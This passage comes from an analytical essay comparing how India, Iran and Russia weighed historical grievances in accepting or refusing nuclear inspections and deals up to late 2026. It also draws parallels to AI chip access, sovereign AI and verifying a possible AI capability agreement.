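The deal still nearly brought the government down. Singh's coalition relied on about 60 MPs from the Communist and other Left parties, who supported it without joining it. They worried less about the inspectors than about the deal tying India's foreign policy to Washington. They pointed to the Hyde Act, the 2006 American law that cleared the way for the deal and made India's help in isolating Iran an aim of American policy. The opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), whose government had carried out the 1998 tests, objected that the deal would stop India from testing again.

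The Left withdrew its support in July 2008, when the government went to the IAEA with its inspection agreement. Singh called a confidence vote and won it on 22 July by 275 votes to 256, after the Samajwadi Party, a regional party that had opposed the deal, changed sides. During the debate, BJP members waved bundles of banknotes that they claimed were bribes. In September the Nuclear Suppliers Group made its exception for India.

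The vote shows that a leader can incur a concession cost and survive it. But more even terms could not have satisfied the Left, because it objected to the partner itself, and the decision rule does not account for that kind of objection. Singh did not suffer for the deal in the 2009 general election. His Congress party gained seats and the Left lost more than half of its own, although voters had many other concerns.

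### Bhopal and the liability law

India's next dispute over nuclear terms involved the memory of a disaster at a foreign company's plant. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American firm, and killed thousands of people. The company settled for $470 million, which many survivors considered far too little, and its chairman never stood trial in India. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering who should pay for a nuclear accident, a court sentenced seven Indian former managers and staff to two years in prison, and the public was furious.

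Most countries make the operator of a nuclear plant liable and protect the companies that supply its equipment. The law India passed that August let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. The BJP and the Left together resisted American pressure to weaken this clause, according to *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, a critical article that The South First and The Wire both published. Foreign suppliers regarded the clause as a serious risk, and the liability law prevented much of the trade that the 2008 deal had opened. No American company built a reactor in India in the next fifteen years.

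In December 2025 a BJP government replaced the law in less than a week of parliamentary business. The new act removes the clause on defective equipment and, according to *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026), also ends the state's monopoly on nuclear power generation. The article in The South First and The Wire connects the change to difficult trade talks with the Trump administration, which wanted more business for American firms. Bhopal was as well known in 2025 as it had been in 2010, but the BJP was now in power and wanted investment. The party's reversal suggests that a memory restricts a government most when rival parties are ready to use it against the government.

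### AI access

In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced AI chips. It let 18 close partners buy the chips almost freely, virtually barred China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and limited how much computing power the rest, including India, could import. The rule ranked countries as the NPT did, but the American government had made it alone and could end it alone. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

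Two months later Indians saw that private companies could also cut them off. After the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, a large Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and cloud services. The American company was in effect applying European sanctions inside India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services.

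The Indian government responded to this dependence by joining more arrangements. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals that had started two months earlier without India. The same month, companies from the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed to build a large AI supercomputer in India. The Emirates will pay for it and American firms will supply the chips, but Indian rules will govern the machine and its data must stay in the country (Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). India took the same approach in 2006, when it accepted foreign technology but insisted on controlling how it would apply at home.

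In June 2026 the US government moved to restrict foreign nationals' access to certain advanced AI models, citing national security. Business Today, an Indian magazine, responded by recalling that India won its political freedom in 1947 and asking whether a country could be sovereign if others controlled its technology. It also repeated an earlier warning by Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, that India risked "technological colonisation" without AI of its own. Raghavan proposed building Indian models, but accepted that India would have to import chips, perhaps for another five years.

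India has therefore both refused nuclear rules and joined on better terms, depending largely on what it had to bargain with. It has refused the NPT since 1968 because signing would have put it permanently in the treaty's lower class. It accepted inspectors in 2008, when it already had nuclear weapons and the United States wanted closer ties, partly as a counterweight to China. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. India's position is weaker in AI because American firms had supplied all 38,000 specialised processors in the government's computing programme as of early 2026. India can argue over the rules for using them but would find it hard to refuse those rules.

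The 2008 compromise also made the arrangement less safe. Letting India choose which facilities to open made inspection acceptable at home, but it left eight reactors and a large stock of plutonium off limits to inspectors. Suppliers could decide to tolerate this because India already had the bomb. An AI agreement on the same pattern would let each government choose which data centres to open, and a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would do it in one of the others.

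## Iran and limits on enrichment

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, the status that India refused. In 2015 it also accepted limits on uranium enrichment, a technology it prized, and unusually intrusive inspections, although its leaders constantly invoke a history of foreign coercion. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both, so a limit on enrichment also limits how quickly a country could build a weapon.

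### The concessions Iranians remember

In 1828, after losing a war to Russia, Iran signed the Treaty of Turkmenchay. It gave up Yerevan and Nakhchivan, agreed to pay 20 million silver roubles and granted Russians in Iran special legal privileges. A year later a crowd in Tehran killed the Russian envoy, Alexander Griboyedov, who had helped to negotiate the treaty. Iranians now commonly use "Turkmenchay" for any agreement in which a ruler signs away the country's interests. They used it in 2020 about a proposed 25-year partnership with China, although China had no part in the earlier coercion.

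Clerics recall the tobacco protest of 1891–92 as proof that they can undo a ruler's bad bargain with foreigners, even after he has signed it. In 1890 Naser al-Din Shah sold a British businessman a fifty-year monopoly over Iran's tobacco. Merchants and clerics protested, and in December 1891 a religious ruling attributed to the senior Shia cleric Mirza Hasan Shirazi forbade smoking. So many people obeyed that the shah cancelled the monopoly the next month, though Iran had to borrow £500,000 to compensate the company that held it.

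Prime Minister Mosaddegh nationalised the British-owned oil industry in 1951, two years before the coup that removed him. Iranian officials have compared enrichment to oil, saying that both belong to the nation and that foreigners want to control them. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader from 1989 until his death in 2026, argued that the coup showed Mosaddegh's mistake in trusting the Americans to help him against Britain.

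In October 1964 Iran's parliament gave American military personnel and their families immunity from Iranian courts. The cleric Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the 1979 revolution, told a crowd in Qom that an Iranian who ran over an American's dog would face prosecution, while an American cook could run over the shah and go free. The government exiled him within days. Iranians call such immunity "capitulation", a name for the legal privileges foreigners had in the nineteenth century, so the word connects the 1964 law to Turkmenchay.

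The Iran specialist Shahram Chubin gave more weight to a later event, the war with Iraq in the 1980s. In a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Chubin argued that the war radicalised the government and produced an official culture of martyrdom and self-reliance, in which Iran stands alone as a victim. Chubin added that Iran's insistence on equality made it see the two-class nuclear treaty as fundamentally flawed, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

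### The 2015 ceiling and its inspectors

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. According to IntelliNews' *Deal or no deal?* (2026), the agreement's limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to more than twelve months.

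| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | At most 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | At most 300 kg, a cut of 98 per cent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | 6,104 of the oldest type, down from about 19,000 | 10 years |
| Place of enrichment | Natanz only, with none at the underground Fordow site | 15 years |
| Centrifuge manufacture | Monitoring by the IAEA | 20 years |
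| Uranium mines and mills | Monitoring by the IAEA | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA inspect at short notice and ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected to a visit, it had 14 days to reach an agreement with the agency. A commission of the eight parties then had seven days to decide, by five votes if necessary, and Iran had three more days to comply. The Western members could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China together.

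Khamenei said in May 2015 that Iran would not allow inspections of military sites. The agreement did not exempt these sites, but other provisions made inspections easier to accept. Iran would generally admit inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which kept Americans out. At Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past weapons research, Iranian technicians collected the samples themselves while the agency monitored them. Like India's power to choose which of its reactors to list as civilian, these arrangements made verification somewhat less certain in order to protect the host's pride.

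### A right that both sides could read differently

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. Iran argues that this right includes enrichment, which American governments have denied. An interim agreement in 2013 referred to a "mutually defined enrichment program". President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that world powers had recognised Iran's right to enrich, while the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that the text contained no such right.

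The 2015 agreement avoided the dispute in the same way. It provided that Iran would "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", and dealt with enrichment separately. It called the steps on both sides "voluntary measures", presented the limits as part of Iran's own long-term plan, and stated that they set no precedent for other countries. Once Iran had carried out the agreement, other governments were to treat its programme like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council dropped its demand, in place since 2006, that Iran stop enriching.

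This wording made the terms look less unequal without changing the number of centrifuges, which is one way to lower the concession cost in the decision rule set out earlier. Tehran could say that foreigners had tried to stop Iranian enrichment but had ended up accepting it. The limits were still severe. *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (Tabaar 2025) quotes the arms-control scholar Steven Miller, who observed that no other state had ever willingly accepted so many constraints or so much transparency.

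### Khamenei's permission

Some hardliners called the agreement a new Turkmenchay. Vigilantes at the airport threatened to lynch Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif when he flew home from the talks, according to *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026), an article for the opposition broadcaster Iran International. During the debate in parliament, one member threatened to bury the head of the nuclear agency in cement. Parliament still approved the agreement that October, by 161 votes to 59.

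The decision depended on Khamenei. In 2013 he had endorsed "heroic flexibility" in diplomacy. The phrase came from a book he had translated as a young cleric, about Imam Hasan, the seventh-century Shia leader who made peace with a stronger rival. A leader with several histories to draw on can find one that permits compromise. Tabaar, a political scientist who reviewed two decades of Khamenei's statements, found that Khamenei was sceptical from the start and gave way because the elite was divided and the public wanted a deal. Many Iranians celebrated the agreement in the streets because they saw it as a way to better relations with the United States.

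Khamenei justified his doubts by listing American promises broken since 1979 and predicting that Washington would hold Iran to the limits without really lifting sanctions. He and the Revolutionary Guards also feared that the deal would strengthen Rouhani's moderates, a domestic concern unrelated to foreign coercion. After allowing the deal, he praised the negotiators but not their work, and later complained that they had ignored his conditions. Although he had the final say, he thus left the elected president and his foreign minister to take most of the blame for the concessions.

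### How the agreement broke down

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. European governments objected but could not protect their companies from the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages.

In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and, unless sanctions on oil and banking ended within two months, to stop applying the Additional Protocol. Rouhani's government opposed the law, which made it harder to return to the agreement just before Joe Biden, who wanted to return to it, took office. In 2021 Iran began to cut inspectors' access and started enriching to 60 per cent, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank.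 By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

That day Israel attacked Iran, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and Washington. The United States then bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Iranian parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed on how inspections of the bombed sites could resume, but Tehran cancelled the arrangement after the agency's board passed a resolution critical of Iran in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

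Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the 2015 agreement and used the agreement's "snapback" clause to restore UN sanctions on 28 September 2025, three weeks before it was due to expire. Iranian hardliners called it unprecedented for the side that broke a deal to be able to punish the side that kept it, though by then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years. Mahmoud Nabavian, a hardline member of parliament, preferred the sanctions to keeping the deal alive and dismissed their effects as almost entirely "psychological", according to The National (2025). Reformists answered that hardliners had helped to wreck the agreement by provoking the West and obstructing the talks to revive it.

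### The offer before the war

*The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program* (Shine, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Tehran was refusing to negotiate while Washington demanded an end to all enrichment. The two governments resumed talks in early 2026, and Iran made an offer in Geneva on 26 February. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reconstructs the offer from officials' descriptions. Iran would stop enriching for several years, then resume at up to 20 per cent to fuel research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, would dilute its existing uranium enriched to 60 per cent and would accept broad IAEA oversight.

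Davenport, who harshly criticizes the American negotiators, concedes that the offer was probably too loose to prevent Iran from building a weapon. The offer was also an opening bid, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked, killing Khamenei.

The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, told reporters that he had offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up enrichment, and that the Iranians had called this "an assault on our dignity". He concluded that they only wanted to enrich. Davenport considers the refusal predictable, because Iran regards enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and Witkoff had not explained how Washington would guarantee the fuel. Iran also had reason to doubt foreign suppliers. The United States stopped fuelling the Tehran research reactor after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received the enriched uranium it expected from Eurodif, a French-based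 enrichment venture in which it had invested in the 1970s.

### The June memorandum and the later deadlock

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. The memorandum, reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), committed both countries to respect each other's sovereignty and not to interfere in each other's affairs. Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The two sides would "discuss the issue of enrichment" and other matters about Iran's nuclear needs. The memorandum didn't mention a right to enrich, and the only cap it placed on the nuclear programme was a freeze during the talks.

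Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, announced that he had given permission for diplomacy despite holding a "different view". His father had also approved diplomacy while keeping his distance from it. Militants chanted death threats against the negotiators, and Turani notes that some of the loudest critics, including Nabavian, had also led the opposition in 2015.

The two governments soon gave conflicting accounts of their agreement. On 22 June, Vice President JD Vance said that Tehran would invite IAEA inspectors back (The Korea Times, *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country*, 2026). The same day, the Iranian spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei denied any new commitment, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026). Each was speaking to critics at home. Vance had to show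 what America had gained, and his announcement made any return of inspectors look like a concession to Washington.

The United States and Iran also disagreed about how long the limits on enrichment should last. According to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Trump suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter suspension. Fighting resumed within two weeks of the announcement, and by August the talks had collapsed. An opinion article in Middle East Monitor, *Iran’s supreme leader is back in control* (2026), suggested that Mojtaba Khamenei's return to full authority might be the reason.

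In November Iran's president said the leader had delegated special powers to the government, which was seeking to end the conflict through dialogue (Dunya News' *Mojtaba Khamenei empowers Iranian govt to negotiate with US* (2026)). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said a deal on the enriched uranium was feasible if the material stayed in Iran for Tehran to use as it needed (Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026)). Trump had by then dismissed the June memorandum as a waste of time. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and the leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

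### Old memories, fear of attack and a broken deal

Iran's change of position on sending its enriched uranium abroad is the best way to compare these three explanations. In December 2015 it shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium under the agreement. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that in November 2026 the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council ruled out sending any abroad. Turkmenchay and the 1953 coup were equally well known in both years, so they cannot explain the change. Iran even sent the 2015 uranium to Russia, which had imposed Turkmenchay. Iranian politicians use the treaty's name to mean surrender, but the treaty evidently does not determine which countries they trust.

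The broken deal explains the change better. When Trump withdrew in 2018, Iran had already given up almost all its stock and had no quick way to recover it. Iran would keep any uranium it dilutes at home if Washington left again. Under the decision rule, the withdrawal reduced the value of any new deal to Iranian leaders, whatever the public thought of the terms. But the 2025 strikes also came between the two decisions, and a government that has just lost its enrichment plants has more reason to keep its remaining uranium.

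The order of events helps separate the effect of the broken deal from that of the strikes. Iran cut back inspections in 2021, four years before the strikes, under a law that tied access to the lifting of sanctions. The cutback looks like a response to the broken deal, although Fakhrizadeh's assassination and sabotage at Natanz had already given Iran reason to fear for its people and sites.

Fear of attack better explains which sites Iran closed to inspectors after June 2025. Inspectors kept visiting the Tehran research reactor and the Bushehr power station, both undamaged, but not the bombed sites. In November 2026, Iran told IAEA members that information from inspections could reach Washington and help it plan more strikes, and cited an American reward of up to $20 million for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*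 (2026). A government hiding surviving equipment would close the same sites, so the pattern doesn't prove that Iran's stated reason is the real one.

Fear of attack did not make Iran concede more. In *Two Wars Later, Iran's Nuclear Question Is Still on the Table* (Menton and Tabaar, 2026), Tabaar reports that before the February war Iranian leaders expected an attack sooner or later whether or not they signed a nuclear deal, because their enemies also wanted to destroy their missiles. On that view, a concession would not have made them safer.

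The older memories are most plausible as an explanation for Iran's demand to enrich uranium at home, the one demand it has hardly changed. Iran insisted on it in 2013, 2015 and 2026, despite sanctions and two wars. It would negotiate over the level and quantity of enrichment, and even a pause of several years, but it would not give up the principle. A wish to keep the option of a bomb would also explain this, and so would distrust of fuel suppliers. The history of oil and foreign legal privilege may explain why Iranian leaders can present the demand as a matter of dignity to people who care little about centrifuges, but the evidence does not show that this history created the demand.

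### How a broken deal renews a memory

Most Iranians never experienced the coup, but millions of adults watched the 2015 agreement fail. Khamenei had already been telling a story of American promises broken since 1979, and the US withdrawal gave him a new example. State-controlled media then attacked Rouhani and his negotiators for trusting Washington, the same fault Khamenei found in Mosaddegh.

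Tabaar sees signs that public opinion has moved in the same direction. Surveys, government polls and elite commentary suggest that Iranians who used to ask why the country would need a bomb now ask why it hasn't built one. Many of them had seen the nuclear programme as the regime's risky project and welcomed limits on it. Tabaar cautions that nobody knows how deep the change is or whether a credible offer could reverse it. The change also followed a war as well as a broken agreement.

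The government has also widened the history it celebrates. In November 2025 Tehran's city authorities unveiled a statue of the Roman emperor Valerian kneeling before the Persian king Shapur I, according to Iran International. Displays around it recalled a local commander who had fought the British and a rebel who had resisted Russian troops. For decades the Islamic Republic had played down the pre-Islamic kings, and in 2011 Khamenei had dismissed accounts of their victories. Critics called the change hypocritical because the authorities still closed the tomb of Cyrus the Great each year to prevent gatherings.

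For future agreements, the change in the elite may matter more than the statue. Menton and Tabaar describe a debate in which Iran may never again allow as much inspection as in 2015, and Tabaar thinks its leaders have become more wary of diplomacy than of war. Tabaar therefore suggests that each side promise only to refrain from certain actions. Iran would not enrich uranium or dig up its buried uranium, and the United States would not fully enforce some sanctions. Tehran and the Biden administration had a similar informal understanding. Hardliners would have no signed treaty to compare with Turkmenchay, and either side could leave without having given up anything permanently. However, Tabaar's sketch does not include inspectors, and Menton considers credible oversight essential to any settlement.

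## Russia and inspection by its rivals

Russia is in a different position from India and Iran. It forced the Treaty of Turkmenchay on Iran, it sent troops to Beijing in 1900, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its nuclear weapons. Its officials complain mostly about lost status. Moscow governed one of the world's two superpowers until 1991, and by 1992 it was accepting American money to dismantle its missiles. It refused American plans for inspection in 1946 and 1955, let inspectors in from 1986 and shut them out in 2022. These dates can be used to check whether the memory of past wrongs came before or after each decision.

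### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work in every country. The United States would reduce its stock of bombs in stages, each only after a further stage of international control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch had added a clause on enforcement to an earlier American draft, according to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

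Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the bomb first. A 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand summarises the Soviet objection that Baruch's plan postponed everything essential. Inspectors would survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs. The new authority would decide by majority vote, and nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which relies on a Moscow encyclopedia, points out that Washington commanded the majority. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection at the UN, and the plan removed it from the most important decisions. A government with no history of foreign coercion could have raised all these objections.

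The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, discussed their answer. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. A Soviet plan of June 1947 offered limited inspection, again under the Security Council, according to an American chronology posted by the human rights group ICAAD. Moscow could therefore accept inspectors in principle if it could block any action based on their reports.

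The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan because he wanted his own bomb. The timing favours this explanation, since he ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet scientists tested their first device in 1949. According to the Wilson Center, Gromyko had no doubt forty years after the talks that Stalin would have built the bomb anyway, because Stalin knew that President Truman would keep the American ones. The unequal order of steps still mattered because it let Stalin refuse without appearing to oppose disarmament, much as Indian officials in 1968 chose their public objections for effect.

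Some researchers now treat the plan's failure as a warning for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. A fairer order of steps would answer that objection, but if Gromyko was right about Stalin, it would not have saved the plan in 1946.

### Eisenhower's offer of open skies

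At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other maps of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He explained the idea to the Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, over a buffet. The American ambassador Charles Bohlen, in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would only confirm what each side's spies already partly knew, and would leave every weapon in place.

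Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, that Zhukov would have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov agreed, but said this was true in wartime. He had been chief of the General Staff when Germany attacked in June 1941, so he knew well what a surprise attack could do. The memory of 1941 gave him reason both to want more warning and to keep foreigners out.

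In October Washington offered to include its overseas bases, but the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, refused again in February 1956, according to ICAAD's chronology. The Soviet government preferred its own plan, under which inspectors would watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs that an army was gathering.

Open Skies offered both countries the same terms, but the Soviet Union had more to lose. Anyone could already buy detailed maps of the United States, while secrecy hid how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. Under the decision rule set out earlier, the terms would have looked even (a low d), but losing that secrecy made the deal worse for Moscow than no deal. Khrushchev was also right about the spying. Eisenhower had approved development of the U-2 spy plane the year before the proposal, and American pilots began secret flights over Soviet territory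 in 1956.

Soviet leaders were sometimes willing to accept inspectors. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year to help verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the 1963 treaty covered only the kinds of tests that could be detected from outside the country.

### Why Gorbachev let inspectors in

In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told a 35-nation conference in Stockholm that Moscow would accept on-site inspection. Under the agreement adopted that September, any member could demand to inspect another's military activities. The host could not refuse and had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours, but no country had to accept more than three inspections a year.

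In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which meant 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. The treaty let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for up to 13 years, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

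Reciprocity made these terms easier to accept, but open skies had been reciprocal too. One difference was that by 1986 the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States, so inspectors would no longer reveal that it was far behind. It also needed to spend less on its military, especially after oil prices fell that year. But its economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, had not responded by inviting inspectors.

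The change of leader explains the timing better. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985 and replaced his foreign minister, Gromyko, that July. As a boy in southern Russia, Gorbachev lived through several months of German occupation, and so remembered invasion more directly than most later Russian officials. He concluded that the Soviet Union would be safer if its rivals could see more of what it was doing.

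Washington also disliked being inspected. Its negotiators had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, at any time. When Gorbachev showed that he was ready to agree, the Reagan administration withdrew the demand in August 1987, because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors on their premises.

### American money and the memory of the 1990s

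In November 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union broke up, the US Congress approved money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By 2012 the programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Americans paid contractors, supplied equipment and visited Russian sites to check how Russians were using it. Russia had no comparable role in the United States. The 1992 agreement also made Russia responsible for almost all damage from accidents, including accidents that American contractors caused.

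Russia renewed these terms in 2006 but announced in October 2012 that it would not do so again. When they expired in June 2013, a narrower agreement replaced them, which continued work on nuclear security but ended American help with dismantling missiles. Russian officials objected to the liability terms and to the access. Oil revenue had also made it possible for Russia to pay for the work itself. Poverty had made the terms acceptable in 1992, and the decision rule predicts that they would end once Russia could more easily do without a deal.

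In October 2017, Vladimir Putin complained at the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, about the access Americans had gained under a 1993 agreement, in which Russia converted weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations. He said that American specialists had gone to work every day at a uranium plant in the Urals, in rooms with American flags, and he called the agreement almost entirely one-sided. He told a questioner that Russia's greatest mistake had been to trust the West too much.

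Russia's official account of the 1990s combines economic collapse, national weakness and NATO's eastward expansion, which Russian officials say broke a promise made to Gorbachev. Western leaders discussed limits on NATO expansion with him in 1990, but no treaty contains one. In August 2023 the government presented a new history textbook for final-year pupils, written by Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to Putin, and Anatoly Torkunov, head of Moscow's diplomatic university. It presents Western governments as fixated on destabilising Russia, and the invasion of Ukraine as a response to them.

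The Chinese campaign taught people about an old war they had not seen, but Russians over 40 remember the 1990s themselves. Even so, regret over the Soviet collapse has fallen and risen again. The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, found that 75 per cent of respondents regretted it in 2000, about half in 2012 and 66 per cent in 2018. Regret was near its lowest when Moscow ended the old Nunn-Lugar terms, so a surge of nostalgia does not explain that decision. The textbook does not explain Russia's refusal of inspections either, because it appeared a year after Russia had stopped them.

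### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side's deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Both sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but Russia barred American inspectors from its sites in August 2022.

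Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) complained that Washington wanted to restart inspections on terms that gave it "unilateral advantages". After the invasion of Ukraine, Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian planes and made transit visas harder to obtain, so Russian inspectors would struggle to reach America while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The ministry appealed to "parity and equality" and called its halt to inspections temporary. Washington replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. The statement also cited American COVID-19 case numbers, a reason largely unrelated to equality.

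Putin gave a different reason when he suspended the treaty on 21 February 2023. Meduza (2023) reported that he called it nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine to attack Russian aviation. In the same speech he repeated the complaint that Russia could not properly inspect American sites. He also said, in the text published by Kyiv Post, that Western leaders sought Russia's "strategic defeat", which he took to mean that they planned "to finish us once and for all". Russia and the United States could have negotiated over flights and visas, but a government that believed this had a reason to refuse inspectors on any terms.

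Russia kept to New START's limits without the inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired, again without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared both countries free to choose their next steps. Satellites can count missile silos reasonably well, so limits on missiles keep some value without inspectors. A capability ceiling for AI would lose more, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show which model it is training.

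In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contains no limits or inspections and does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for talking about starting formal arms-control negotiations, either two-way or three-way (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

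The memory of the 1990s is therefore a poor predictor of the timing of Russia's choices. Putin had complained about Americans in Russian plants more than three years before he extended a treaty that admitted American inspectors. It is a somewhat better predictor of the kind of terms Russia accepted. After its recovery, Russia gave up arrangements in which only Americans had access, but until the war in Ukraine it kept the one in which both sides did. Any strong state would prefer reciprocal terms, however, so this pattern is weak evidence that humiliation was the reason.

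### Western chips and Russian models

The war has also given Russian leaders a new grievance about technology. After the invasion, Western governments cut off sales of advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers, and Nvidia closed its Russian office. On 26 November 2026 Putin told AI Journey, the Russian bank Sber's conference, that Russia must avoid a situation where someone abroad presses a button and everything stops working. In remarks quoted in Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he recalled that "our partners simply left" and put Russian companies in a difficult position. He presented this as a lesson about relying on foreigners, though the companies had left because Russia invaded Ukraine.

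Putin's second worry was that models trained on foreign values would quietly pass those values on to millions of people, and he urged Russian institutions to digitise more material for training Russian ones. A year earlier he had called home-grown generative AI a matter of national sovereignty and ruled out "critical dependence on foreign systems", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 he called for Russian developers to build and train their main models without foreign software libraries, as www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reported. That would be hard to do, because most AI developers worldwide use American libraries.

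In practice, Russian officials worry much less about depending on China. At the start of 2025 Putin ordered the government and Sber to cooperate with China on AI. Moscow therefore seems to object mainly to dependence on countries that have imposed sanctions on it, and recent events explain that better than older invasions do.

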